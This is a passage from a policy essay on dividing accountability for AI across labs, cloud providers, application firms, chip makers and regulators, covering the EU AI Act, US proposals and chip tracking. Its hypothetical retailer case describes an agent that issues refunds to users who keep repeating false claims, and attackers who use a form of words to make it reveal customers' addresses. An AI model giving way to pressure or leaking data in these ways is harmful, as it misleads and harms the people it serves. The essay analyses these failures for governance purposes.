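The argument from knowledge applies especially to AI agents, which choose their own steps towards a goal and act on other systems, for instance by making payments. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens when a regulated business, such as a bank, uses one. The developer knows the model's limits and how it tends to fail, but not how each customer will use it. The company that adapts the model is often smaller and less technically capable, yet it tailors the model to the setting where harm may occur. The bank has the best idea of the damage a failure would do, but may never hear about weaknesses the developer has found.

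Reed and colleagues give three reasons why the bank might not know about a risk:

- A supplier knows about the risk but keeps it to itself, most likely for reasons of commercial confidentiality.
- A supplier has created the risk without realising it, because autonomous systems behave in ways that are hard to foresee.
- The risk comes from the way different suppliers' technologies interact, so it may not appear until the bank starts using the finished system.

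Common ownership would remove most of the commercial reason for secrecy, since a lab has little need to hide test results from its own product team. It would help less with risks that nobody has noticed. Engineers with access to every part could test the whole system and should find some dangerous interactions before release, but they would still have to think of the right tests.

Such interactions can arise even from system prompts, which are instructions a company gives a model in addition to what the user types. *Position is Power* (2025) points out that every organisation in a chain can add its own prompt but can see only what it has added. Two sensible instructions can therefore conflict without either organisation knowing.

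Reed and colleagues would keep the regulated business primarily responsible, but also hold its suppliers responsible according to their contribution, knowledge and control. They do not propose a single owner. Microsoft, which funded the research, develops and supplies AI itself, so the proposal would probably add to its duties rather than favour it.

### A customer-service agent built by four firms

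A hypothetical furniture retailer shows how the three arguments fit together. The retailer uses an AI agent that can look up orders and issue refunds. A training lab made the model, and a cloud company acts as the serving provider. An application company built the agent and sells it to many retailers. The furniture retailer connected the agent to its own order and payment systems. Four things then go wrong:

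- **False claims:** The lab's unpublished tests show that the model gives way when a user keeps repeating something untrue. Customers discover that they can get a refund by insisting that a member of staff promised them one.
- **A missing warning:** The application company tells the agent to warn customers that they will lose their deposit if they cancel an order. The serving provider separately tells the model to keep its answers short, and the agent starts leaving out the warning.
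- **Double refunds:** The lab releases a better version of the model, which repeats a command if it gets no reply within a few seconds. The retailer's payment system is slow and treats each repeated command as a new refund.
- **Stolen addresses:** Criminals find a form of words that makes the agent reveal other customers' addresses, and use it against dozens of retailers.

| Fault | Who could have known? | Who could have fixed it? | Who pays first? |
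|---|---|---|---|
| False claims | The lab, from its tests | The lab, by retraining; the application company, by requiring proof from the order record | The retailer |
| Missing warning | No firm alone, because each saw only its own instruction | Either author, after comparing instructions | Customers who lose deposits |
| Double refunds | No firm alone, without a joint test of the new model and the payment system | The retailer, by rejecting repeats; the application company, by keeping the old version if it is still available | The retailer |
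| Stolen addresses | The application company, by comparing attacks on different retailers | The application company, by restricting access to records; the lab, by retraining | Customers, then perhaps the retailer |

The retailer pays first for two faults it had little chance of foreseeing. It could try to recover the money, but Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues (2025) note in *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* that model providers can impose terms that disclaim responsibility, and that buyers with few alternatives have little power to negotiate. Each company's support desk may also send injured people on to the next. In the case of the stolen addresses, the serving provider could stop the attacks by closing the application company's account, but that would also cut off every honest retailer that uses the agent.

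Now suppose that one large retailer trains and runs the model, builds the agent and owns the payment system. Its testers can tell the product team about the false claims, and the product team can require proof from the order record before the agent pays. One person can read all the instructions and notice that two of them conflict. The retailer can also try each new version on a small share of its customers and go back to the old one if refunds suddenly increase. When something goes wrong, it has no AI supplier to blame and bears the cost of both the failure and the repair, which should give it more reason to prevent failures.

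The integrated retailer sees only the attacks on its own customers, so it might miss a pattern that an application company serving dozens of retailers could spot. The retailer's departments may also fail to share what they know, much as Widder and Nafus's interviewees left ethics work to other people. Owning the chips would not affect any of the four faults.

### One company judging itself

The integrated retailer also decides how much anyone else learns. It could correct the false-claims fault without telling other companies that use similar models. Customers who lost their deposits might never find out that the agent should have warned them, and everyone with the evidence would work for the company that owed those customers money.

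Hopkins and colleagues examine this trade-off in a hypothetical medical case. A records platform connects hospitals to two AI products. One transcribes doctors' speech, and the other estimates each patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. An update improves the transcription overall but makes it worse at a few medical terms when doctors with certain accents say them. The mistakes enter patients' records and cause the sepsis model to misjudge some patients' risk. Several hospitals stop buying the sepsis model, even though its maker has changed nothing.

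If one company owns the platform and both models, it can repair the fault more easily and test updates before releasing them widely. But Hopkins and colleagues think it has little incentive to admit responsibility or offer compensation, and could claim that the hospital set up the system badly. It might also delay the repair if the fault affected only a few doctors. The hospital couldn't easily reject just the transcription product or move to another provider.

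If one company makes both models and another runs the records platform, the platform company can observe changes in the models and their effects in hospitals, so it may notice the harm early and press for a repair. If every firm is separate, a hospital can replace the sepsis product easily, but the new one may depend on the same faulty transcription. Getting compensation through the courts is fairly straightforward in such a market if the hospital knows who all the suppliers are and can trace the fault.

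Hopkins and colleagues are reasoning about how companies would probably behave, and real integrated companies may be more or less open than they suggest. But separate firms have some reason to investigate one another. A retailer that has paid refunds twice wants its money back, so it may demand records from the application company, which then has a reason to show that the lab's update caused the problem. The dispute may be slow, or the retailer may be too small to pursue it. If the dispute does go ahead, more than one company will probably have letters and test results that a regulator can request.

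An integrated company could let outsiders check its work without giving up control of the system. Shevlane suggests that a developer could let academic researchers run tests on a private model to learn how it works internally, without giving them the weights. The company could still repair faults as quickly as before, but it would no longer be the only judge of whether the model was safe. Unless the law required this access, though, the company could choose the researchers and withdraw their access if it disliked the results.

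## The case that legal duties matter more than ownership

People who favour legal duties care less about who owns each stage than about who is legally required to look for dangers, report them and act on them. A law could stop an integrated company from shutting out researchers whose results it disliked. It could also make a separate lab tell its customers about the faults it had found. Supporters argue that if the firms responsible for every stage have these duties, oversight can work in one large company or along a chain of small ones.

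### Duties that follow the role

The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the US Commerce Department, took roughly this position in March 2024. NTIA's *Ensure Accountability Across the AI Lifecycle and Value Chain* concluded that both the developers of a model and the companies that deploy it should be accountable. Commenters had disagreed about this. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, wanted regulators to focus on the companies that deploy algorithms, because their decisions affect society most. Others replied that developers know things about a model that nobody else does. ARC, a research group, added that testers need to be able to fine-tune a model, because testing only its intended use could miss dangerous abilities.

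NTIA proposed that developers tell deployers what a model was meant for, and that deployers report back on how they had altered it and what effects it had. The agency left the harder question of how to divide responsibility between them to others.

*Effective Accountability Along the AI Value Chain*, from the software industry association BSA, sorts firms into developers, which make models or systems; integrators, which build someone else's model into a product; and deployers, which use the product. Like Reed and colleagues, BSA starts from the fact that each firm knows different things. It wants each firm's duties to match what that firm can find out and change, much as privacy law treats a company that decides how to use personal data differently from one that only processes the data for it.

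One company can be both developer and deployer. BSA gives the example of a cybersecurity firm that writes software to monitor network traffic and then runs it on its own systems. An integrated company would therefore owe the duties of every role it fills, so the approach can be neutral about ownership, at least in principle.

BSA's proposal has a weakness that suits its members, who would benefit from rules that limit what each of them is responsible for. If a company's duties extend only to what it already knows, it has little reason to find out more. NTIA's two-way reporting would help, because a developer that received a deployer's report could not claim ignorance. BSA's three roles also leave out the chip maker and the compute provider.

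The Ada Lovelace Institute in Britain has worked through a case in which several regulators share oversight of one product. A developer sells hospitals a tool that looks for lung cancer in X-rays, and buys another company's voice-recognition model to transcribe doctors' comments. The medicines regulator assesses the tool's safety, the data protection regulator can ask for documents on the models inside it, and the care regulator looks at how the hospital treats patients. The institute proposes making suppliers disclose enough for each regulator to do its work, and giving hospitals a way to report problems back up the supply chain. It also warns that a small company selling the final product may lack the power to fix the problems it finds.

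### Europe's division of duties

The European Union's AI Act is the most developed law of this kind. It took effect in stages from August 2024, and the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended it in July 2026. Under the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the Act applies to companies that supply AI in the EU even if they are based elsewhere.

Article 53, which the Omnibus did not amend, covers the providers of general-purpose models, in most cases the training labs. A lab must keep technical documentation for the AI Office, the European Commission's AI regulator. It must also give companies that build on the model enough information to understand the model's capabilities and limits. Labs that publish a model's weights under an open-source licence are exempt from both duties, unless the model is powerful enough to pose what the Act calls systemic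 risk. The Act presumes this risk when training the model took more than 10²⁵ operations. Labs whose models pose systemic risk must also test them for dangers, protect them from theft and report serious incidents.

The Act's heaviest duties for finished products apply only to high-risk systems, such as those that decide who gets into a university. Most of those duties fall on the system's provider. Under Article 25, a company becomes the provider if it puts its own name on another firm's high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or repurposes an ordinary system for a high-risk use.

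When that happens, the original provider is no longer responsible for the altered system, but the European Union's new wording requires it to give the new provider technical documentation and access for testing, and to disclose known limitations and ways the system fails. This would address one of the causes of ignorance that Reed and colleagues identified, a supplier keeping a known risk to itself. However, the original provider escapes the duty if it has clearly specified that customers may not turn its system into a high-risk one, which it could do in its standard terms.

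A separate paragraph of Article 25 requires the provider of a high-risk system to have a written agreement with any firm that supplies a model, tool, service or component for it. The agreement must set out the information and technical access the supplier will give the provider. The wording seems broad enough to include a cloud company that runs the model. The paragraph exempts most free open-source components but not general-purpose models, so a lab that publishes its weights would apparently need an agreement with every company that builds a high-risk product on them. That seems hard to do, since the lab may not know who has downloaded the model.

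Under guidelines that the Commission issued in July 2025, a company that fine-tunes a model becomes the provider of a new one only if it uses more than one third of the computing used to train the original. If a lab used 3 × 10²⁵ operations to train a model, the company would have to use more than 10²⁵ of its own to exceed the threshold. Fine-tuning on a few thousand documents might take 10²¹, one ten-thousandth of that. Nearly all application companies will therefore stay below the threshold, even though a small amount of fine-tuning can remove a model's safeguards. They may still have duties as providers of a high-risk system, but no one takes on the lab's duties for the changed model.

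Ownership still partly determines who supervises an AI system. Under the amended Article 75, the AI Office alone supervises a system if one company or corporate group developed both the system and the general-purpose model inside it. If unrelated companies developed them, national authorities normally supervise the system while the AI Office supervises the model. The AI Office also supervises systems built into the largest online platforms and search engines, whoever made the model.

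*Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a summary by Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS, lists the exceptions: AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as machinery, and AI that courts, police, border authorities and financial institutions use. National authorities supervise these even if one company made everything. Owning chips or data centres makes no difference under Article 75. A non-voting minority stake, such as Amazon's in Anthropic, probably makes no difference either, since it gives Amazon little control over the lab.

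### One product under two kinds of ownership

Suppose a university buys a tool that scores applicants. In the first version, one company trains the model, runs it and builds the tool. In the second, a lab trains the model, a cloud company runs it and an application company builds the tool. The Omnibus delayed the rules for this kind of high-risk system until December 2027.

| Step | One company | Separate firms |
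|---|---|---|
| Releasing the model | The company keeps documentation for the AI Office | The lab does the same, and also informs the application company about the model's abilities and limits |
| Building the tool | The company is the provider | The application company is the provider, and needs written agreements with its suppliers |
| Checking it before sale | The company assesses its own tool | The application company assesses its own tool |
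| Reporting a serious incident | The company tells the AI Office, which informs the national authority | The application company tells the national authority; the lab tells the AI Office if its model poses systemic risk and caused the incident |
| Investigating | The AI Office examines model and tool | A national authority examines the tool and the AI Office the model |

No outsider has to approve either version before it goes on sale, because the Act lets providers of education systems assess their own compliance. The European Union made the AI Office responsible for testing some integrated systems before release, but only those that already needed an outside assessment. The Commission must assign these tests to approved outside bodies, which the provider pays.

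Suppose the tool gives low scores to applicants who write in a second language, and the base model is the cause. If one company made everything, the AI Office can demand its training records, inspect its offices and order it to correct the tool. The university still answers to a national authority for how it used the scores, because the AI Office has sole authority over a system's users only when they belong to the company that supplied it.

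With separate firms, the national authority starts with the application company, which can show what the lab told it. If the authority needs more information about the model, it can ask the AI Office to get it. This will probably take longer, but the investigation has more sources of evidence. The agreement between the two firms shows what each promised to disclose, and the application company can file a complaint against the lab with the AI Office. The integrated company has no such agreement, and there is no separate application company that might complain.

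The European rules therefore make up for some of what each kind of ownership lacks. They give an application company information it couldn't otherwise get, and an integrated company a supervisor who can examine the whole product. They do much less for products that aren't high-risk, which probably include the furniture retailer's refund agent in the earlier example. The lab would owe the application company general documentation but wouldn't have to sign an agreement about access or testing, and the retailer would be entitled to even less.

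### American rules and promises

American rules on dangerous models apply mostly to the lab that trains them. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, covers companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. Its main duties, including publishing a safety framework, apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million, counting their affiliates, so a small lab could gain these duties because a large company bought it. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also regulates developers of the most capable models.

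Under California's SB 53, a chip maker or compute provider has no safety duties unless it trains a model the law covers. SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required operators of large computing clusters to identify customers who were buying enough capacity to train a powerful model. Lennart Heim and his co-authors have proposed a similar duty for compute providers.

The White House included a chip maker in its own arrangement, but participation was voluntary. On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The companies promised internal controls, outside auditors and, according to the Associated Press, a board committee. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court, according to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026).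 These measures concern how each company runs its own affairs, so Nvidia could keep all three promises without asking what a customer was training on its chips.

Anthropic has proposed going beyond voluntary promises. Its *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026) said the government needs the power to stop or discourage companies from releasing models that could well cause a catastrophe. Anthropic then sent members of Congress a draft bill that would cover developers of very large models with yearly AI revenue above $500 million or a yearly AI research budget above $1 billion, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). The bill would not cover application companies or companies that only make chips. Outside evaluators would review each developer regularly and report an imminent danger to the Commerce Department within 72 hours.

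The draft sets a high bar for stopping a model. The danger would have to be foreseeable and near, involve more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 people killed or seriously hurt, and come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escapes its developer's control. Even then, only the Commerce Department could act, by asking a federal judge in Washington for an order. None of the incidents that leading labs had recently disclosed came near those thresholds.

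On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive went further and proposed a law with five elements: risk assessment, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI that improves AI, and a pace of development tied to safety (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). Embedded evaluators are outsiders who work inside a lab with roughly an employee's access. Anthropic had already begun working with some, and Amodei noted that the White House accord recommended similar steps.

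The proposal would cover training and internal use, which customers never see. Companies would have to assess the risks before they trained a new frontier model or used one internally, and would have to disclose serious incidents, according to ANI's *Anthropic Delays New AI Model Training To Boost Safety and Security*. Government bodies or licensed third parties would test the models. Authorities could block a model's training as well as its use if its abilities had passed set limits without matching progress on safeguards, according to the Greek site InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). By contrast, a draft bill described by Baker Botts would let a court halt only a model's release or use, and many of the European duties for models begin only when a company puts a model on the market. Covering training and internal use matters especially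 for an integrated company, which can train a model and use it internally without another firm finding out.

Amodei also wants companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build the next one. Anthropic's own trial period is 14 days. It has also postponed training its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, to improve security and alignment. These steps slow Anthropic down, which makes the proposal more credible, but the gap between 14 days and 60 shows how far a lab may fall short of its own advice while its competitors are free to ignore that advice. Amodei argues that one company backing out of its voluntary commitments is enough to put the public at risk.

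Amodei’s plan would leave existing liability law in place, so a company that obeyed the new rules could still have to pay for harm it caused through carelessness. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, by thezvi, approvingly quotes Amodei as saying that courts should apportion responsibility by fault. This would suit a divided chain, since a court could make a lab pay for a fault in the model and the application company pay for a missing check. The injured person would still have to prove who did what.

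Amodei would also let states pass stricter laws in most areas, but the draft bill that Anthropic circulated a few weeks earlier would override some state laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, subjects close to the first three of his five elements. Anthropic may have changed its position, or it may be willing to trade some state laws for a federal one. Critics of his September essay questioned whether tighter rules would give established labs more influence over the standards everyone has to meet.

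Amodei's plan involves chip makers and compute providers only with regard to China. He wants the United States to block shipments of chips and chip-making equipment to China and to cut off remote access from there to data centres. A compute provider would then have to know where its customers were, but none of his five elements would require it to find out what an American customer was training. On a related question, Benjamin Laufer and his co-authors have studied how much two firms in a chain each spend on safety, depending on which of them a safety rule binds.

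### Someone has to check

Legal duties achieve little if nobody can tell whether a company has met them. Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Says Mandatory Safety Tests Needed for AI Models* (2024) reports Amodei's complaint that nothing verified whether labs followed their published safety plans. "They just said they will," he said. A legal duty stops a company from simply dropping such a plan, but a regulator still has to compare the plan with what the company does.

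The blogger thezvi doubts that Amodei's rules would work against a company determined to get round them. It is unclear who would audit the risk reports and decide whether they were good enough, and he can't see how to specify a report that xAI, Meta or even Anthropic would find difficult to game. As evidence, he notes that Anthropic wrote one safety framework to comply with SB 53 and kept a separate internal policy. A regulator who read only the legal filing might therefore learn little about the rules staff follow, though having two documents doesn't prove bad faith, since a company's own policy can go further than the law. He also reports that embedded evaluators have not received everything an employee can see, partly because labs want to protect trade secrets.

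Other industries have had trouble with supply-chain duties too. The Ada Lovelace Institute describes how gold mined illegally on Indigenous land in Brazil may have ended up in phones, tablets and game consoles, although the electronics companies had codes of conduct for suppliers and some used audits. Such checks can catch many offenders. Apple said it had removed more than 150 smelters and refineries from its supply chain since 2009, but a police investigation in 2021 found gold that the checks may have missed.

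AI agents make checking harder because they may behave differently in each setting. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt argue in *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) that European law treats an AI system as a fairly stable product with clear boundaries, whose makers and users have separate jobs. They describe Anthropic's experiments with a vending machine run by Claude. After early failures, an improved version did much better in Anthropic's own offices. The same system then lost over $1,000 at the Wall Street Journal, where it gave away a PlayStation and ordered live fish. A provider could accurately document the results from its own offices and still leave a customer unprepared for what happened at the newspaper.

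Gardhouse and colleagues think disclosure by providers is not enough when many firms share responsibility for an agent, and that regulators can't rely on occasional inspections to know when to intervene. They also doubt that governments can easily pay for the expertise they would need. The European Union has recognised this problem in its Omnibus, which requires the AI Office to have adequate resources and lets it inspect companies on site and recover its costs from those that break the rules. How much this helps will depend on the office's budget and the people it can hire.

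Putting one office in charge of integrated products also has a drawback. If a national authority suspects such a product of breaking the law, it has to ask the AI Office to investigate, and the Office can take up to four months to say whether it will. The lab may have replaced the model by then. If the Office refuses, the national authority can't take over the case, so a mistake by the Office matters more than it would if another regulator could step in.

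Ownership affects how a regulator can check a lab's claims, even if the legal duties are identical. If a separate firm provides the lab's computing, the regulator can compare the lab's account of a training run with that firm's usage logs, if the law lets it request them. If the lab owns the data centre, the regulator may have to inspect the machines instead.

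## What chip makers and data-centre owners can see and control

A regulator who doubts a lab's account of a training run could question the lab's chip maker and compute provider. The chip maker knows how many chips it sold and who bought them. The compute provider knows which customer is using its machines, how many it uses and for how long. Neither normally knows what the customer's model can do.

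### What a chip maker knows after a sale

A chip maker has the most influence before it ships the chips, when it can refuse an order, delay it or ask what the chips are for. After delivery, the buyer can move, lease or resell the chips, and they keep working. The chip maker can still refuse to service or support them, as Nvidia says it does for systems that smugglers have diverted, according to Tom's Hardware's *US Senators call for a halt to Nvidia GPU exports*. This probably makes smuggled chips less convenient, but people still want them. The research group C4ADS (2026) found in September that restricted Nvidia chips were still reaching China, some through universities and some through Southeast Asia.

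Sales records may name only the first buyer. Erich Grunewald, who studies chip policy at the think tank IAPS, describes the usual method of smuggling chips into China in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. A shell company or distributor imports the chips legally into Malaysia or another third country, relabels them, ships them to China and disappears. A shipment may contain a handful of chips or 10,000.

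Chip sellers' knowledge of their customers also depends on what the law requires them to ask. US officials drafting terms for the sale of Nvidia's H200 chips to China wanted sellers to identify their cloud customers before shipping and to vet anyone buying more than a few thousand chips. Nvidia's top lawyer called the cloud-customer requirement a deal-killer, and the company tried to raise the vetting threshold to tens of thousands of chips, according to Semafor reporting relayed in Freedom Bunker's *He Wants This To Go Fast* (2026).

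### Why governments use chip exports as a lever

Governments find chips easier to control than the other ingredients of AI. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) gives three reasons. Large training runs need buildings full of hardware and a lot of electricity, so they are hard to hide. A government can stop someone from getting chips, whereas data and algorithms are easy to copy. Officials can also count chips and estimate how much computation they can do. Control is easier still because very few companies can make the most advanced chips.

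The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. The rules depend on a chip's performance, so they can cover any designer's products. They are meant to limit what China can build and have little to do with whether an American lab is careful. Chinese firms operating in the United States can buy the restricted chips there, according to BISI's *AI Chip Smuggling* (2026).

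The controls also depend on someone being able to find out where chips go after a sale, who uses them and whether a banned customer is renting them over the internet. Ansari points out that the controls provide no way to do any of this. Tracking technology would make some of it possible, and could also help a safety regulator find out which companies have enough chips for a very large training run.

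### Checking where a chip is

One popular way to check a chip's location is to time its reply to a message. A server at a known place sends the message, and the chip sends back a reply signed with its own secret key. Light travels about 300 km in a millisecond, so a reply that arrives after four milliseconds can't have come from more than about 600 km away. If the chip is supposed to be in Kuala Lumpur and the server is there too, a reply from mainland China, about 2,000 km away, would take at least 13 milliseconds. A faster reply therefore rules out mainland China, but a slower one would need further investigation because a busy network also causes delays.

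Location verification would probably be cheap. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* estimates that a software-only system would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. Transformer cites another IAPS estimate, of 100 to 500 new servers at about $25,000 a year each, which comes to $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. Existing servers might be enough, since a demonstration on Nvidia's H100 chips used Google's ordinary cloud service. Even the highest figure is small compared with the $1 billion of Nvidia chips that, according to the Financial Times, reached China in three months.

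Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, warn that anyone who extracted a chip's secret key could fake its location in a timing check, so the chips probably need better protection against tampering. Timing checks are also of little use while chips are in transit or in a warehouse. Inspectors could visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras, which Scher and Thiergart think could start immediately if the owners allowed it. But BISI notes that smugglers can show inspectors replica servers that don't work and keep the real chips elsewhere. IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* suggests using timing checks routinely and sending inspectors when something looks wrong.

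Nvidia has its own tracking tool, Fleet Intelligence. A program on the customer's server collects readings from the graphics processing units (GPUs), the type of chip Nvidia sells for AI, and sends them to a cloud service that Nvidia runs, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026). On the two newest generations of chips, the tool can also confirm cryptographically that the hardware is genuine and that nobody has altered its configuration.

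On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that neoclouds (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States would have to use this tool. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security uses the records in its audits, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’*. *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*, from CBS News, reports that the tool already covered more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs and that Nvidia promised to check customers' sites after delivery. Nvidia gave no timetable and hasn't said what happens to a customer who refuses, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*. The requirement doesn't cover American data centres.

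A chip's location doesn't show who is using it. Some Chinese AI companies rent Nvidia chips in overseas data centres without importing any, as The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips* explains. A location check wouldn't reveal these rentals, because the chips are where they should be.

### Nvidia's objections, and the law in December 2026

Nvidia resisted compulsory tracking for more than a year. According to the Semafor report, it told congressional staff in 2025 that locating chips would require entirely new technology, be easy to fool and create openings for hackers. Nvidia also said it wanted "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." in its chips. A backdoor is a hidden way into a system, and a kill switch would let someone shut the chip down remotely. Transformer adds that foreign customers might distrust American chips and turn to the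 Chinese maker Huawei.

Members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act, the bill behind this dispute, in May 2025. Nvidia's worry about kill switches is reasonable, since hackers or a hostile government might learn to use one, but the bill doesn't call for them. *The Chip Security Act*, a page by the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, quotes a clause that rules out reading the bill as requiring kill switches or anything else that hinders the chip.

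The claim that tracking is impossible now looks weak. In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, still called the requirements untested and potentially unworkable. But Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsored the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that they could comply. They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not confirm his account, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026). Two weeks after the article appeared, Nvidia made its own tool compulsory for some customers. The objection that tracking can be fooled is stronger because of the problem with secret keys, but even an imperfect check can make smuggling more expensive.

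Versions of the bill differ in how much tracking they require. The version that a House committee passed 42–0 in March did not require companies to add location technology or remote shut-off, accepted some existing security practices and let the Commerce Secretary waive parts of the rules, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026). Infobae describes a version that would let companies use site inspections, sworn statements or signals from the chip. Sworn statements would add little to what Nvidia already gets from its customers.

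By early December, congressional leaders had agreed to attach the bill to the annual defence bill, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, but Congress still had to pass the package. The Commerce Department would then have to require a way to track the location of advanced chips sent abroad or monitor the inventory. The package would also include the AI Overwatch Act, which aims to block sales to China of chips as good as Nvidia's Blackwell generation for at least 18 months, and the Match Act, which deals with chipmaking equipment. In November the Trump administration had advised lawmakers on the three bills without endorsing them, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026).

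Even if it passes, the Chip Security Act will only help officials find chips, not turn them off. Foster plans to propose a stricter law next year that would require each advanced chip to have an operating licence and to check it before connecting. This would let the government intervene after a sale, but it would also come much closer to the kill switch that Nvidia objects to.

### Counting and limiting computation on the chip

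A chip could also measure how much computing it does, which is called on-chip metering. Ansari rates 20 ways of overseeing AI through hardware and puts metering among those that still need research. One design spreads up to 10,000 small security blocks across the chip. Each block holds an allowance that runs down as the chip computes, and when it runs out, the chip needs a new licence to continue. The blocks would take up less than 1% of an H100.

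Another design puts a separate processor in a tamper-proof enclosure to monitor everything that goes in and out of the AI chip. The cheapest option is to adapt the counters that chips already contain for finding faults. Ansari considers this option the weakest against someone determined to cheat, because software can access those counters.

A meter of this kind could limit a training run whoever owned the data centre, even at a company that makes everything itself. But Ansari cites an estimate that development would take 18 months to four years and that enough of the new chips would take another four years to spread, for a total of five and a half to eight years. He finds that most of the mechanisms a treaty would need are likewise the ones furthest from being ready.

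### When labs and cloud companies design their own chips

Nvidia's power to hold back AI developers shrinks as more of them design their own chips. A lab with its own design also loses an outside supplier who knows how many chips it has, so if the government asks, the lab will be reporting its own count.

A government loses less oversight, at least for now. Companies like Google and Amazon design chips but don't manufacture them, and TSMC in Taiwan made more than 90% of the world's advanced semiconductors as of 2023, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*. Five new chip designs may still be made in the same few factories. An export rule based on performance would apply to all five, and the manufacturer would know how many of each it had made.

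A chip manufacturer can know how many chips it made and still be wrong about who is buying them. CSIS reports an allegation that Huawei obtained more than two million chips from TSMC through front companies. A manufacturer is also further up the supply chain from the data centre than Nvidia is, and its records would show where it delivered the chips but not where they were installed.

Tracking would also become more complicated. Fleet Intelligence works on Nvidia's chips, so Google, Amazon and OpenAI would each have to build something similar for theirs, and a regulator would have to check that every version worked. If the law required companies to build these tools, in-house chip design would be little more than a nuisance for the regulator. Without such a law, each company would decide whether to build one. Ansari expects the advantage of having so few factories to shrink as more countries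 learn to make advanced chips, and thinks this could happen about as fast as the on-chip mechanisms become ready. New factories beyond the reach of American law would probably weaken export controls much more than new chip designs from American companies.

### Four jobs for a compute provider

Compute providers can monitor how chips are used more closely than chip makers can, because customers keep using the providers' machines. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes giving providers four jobs: security, record keeping, verification and enforcement. It compares them to airlines, which governments use to keep passenger lists, check identities and stop some people from boarding.

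Security means protecting the weights, training data and other secrets on the provider's machines. A large provider can spread the cost of good security over many customers. Record keeping means storing information about who used the machines and how much, which providers already do for billing. Heim and colleagues distinguish record keeping from reporting, which providers would normally do only when the law required it, although a very large training run might justify an automatic report.

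To verify what customers are doing, a provider might check who they are, whether their work looks like training and whether the amount of computing matches what they told the government. Enforcement means limiting or cutting off access, for example if a customer lacks a required licence or an AI system starts spreading like a computer worm. This power is more flexible than an export ban because a provider can cut off one customer and restore its access later, while a chip maker can't recall chips that are already abroad.

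Heim and colleagues describe this scheme as a way to support rules on AI developers, who would keep their own duties. They warn that customers might move to countries with weaker rules, so other governments would need to join. They also say that more record keeping creates risks for privacy and trade secrets, which is one reason they would apply the scheme only to customers using enough computing power for the most advanced models. A provider also might not act against a large customer.

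### What a provider can tell without reading customer data

The table combines the information that Heim and colleagues and Ansari think providers can collect.

| Information | Visible without reading customer data? | Source or limit |
|---|---|---|
| Customer's identity | Yes | Account and payment records, though a shell company can hide the real owner |
| Chips | Yes | Type, number and how they are connected |
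| Hours | Yes | Billing records |
| Power and network traffic | Yes | Readings from the provider's own equipment |
| Type of work | As an estimate | Patterns in the use of power, chips and network |
| Amount of computation | As an estimate | Number of chips, hours and likely speed |
| Training data | No | Needs access to the customer's data |
| Whether the customer ran a particular evaluation | No | Needs access to the customer's code and data |

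A provider can get a useful estimate from the first few rows. Suppose a customer uses 20,000 chips for 90 days, and each chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second. Ninety days is about 7.8 million seconds, so the total is

20,000 × 7.8 × 10⁶ × 4 × 10¹⁴ ≈ 6 × 10²⁵ operations

If all of this computing went into one model, the customer would be well over the European threshold of 10²⁵ operations but under California's 10²⁶. The provider could work this out without opening the customer's files. But it couldn't tell whether the customer had trained one large model or 50 small ones unless it could also distinguish kinds of work and see how the chips were communicating.

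The estimate is also too low if the customer has other providers. If ten companies each supplied a tenth of the computing, each would see about 6 × 10²⁴ operations. Unless someone added up their records, none would have reason to think the customer had passed the European threshold.

The last two rows of the table matter most for judging whether a model is dangerous. A provider could know that a lab had trained an enormous model without knowing whether the lab had tested it for the ability to help make weapons. Heim and colleagues hope that "confidential computing", which uses special hardware to keep data private while a computer processes it, will eventually let customers prove such facts without revealing their secrets, but they think it needs more research first.

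### What became of the American reporting rules

Heim and colleagues built their main example on Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023. It required developers to report any training run of more than 10²⁶ operations to the federal government. It also directed the government to make cloud companies identify their foreign customers and report when those customers trained highly capable models. Heim and colleagues wanted to extend the cloud companies' role to American customers.

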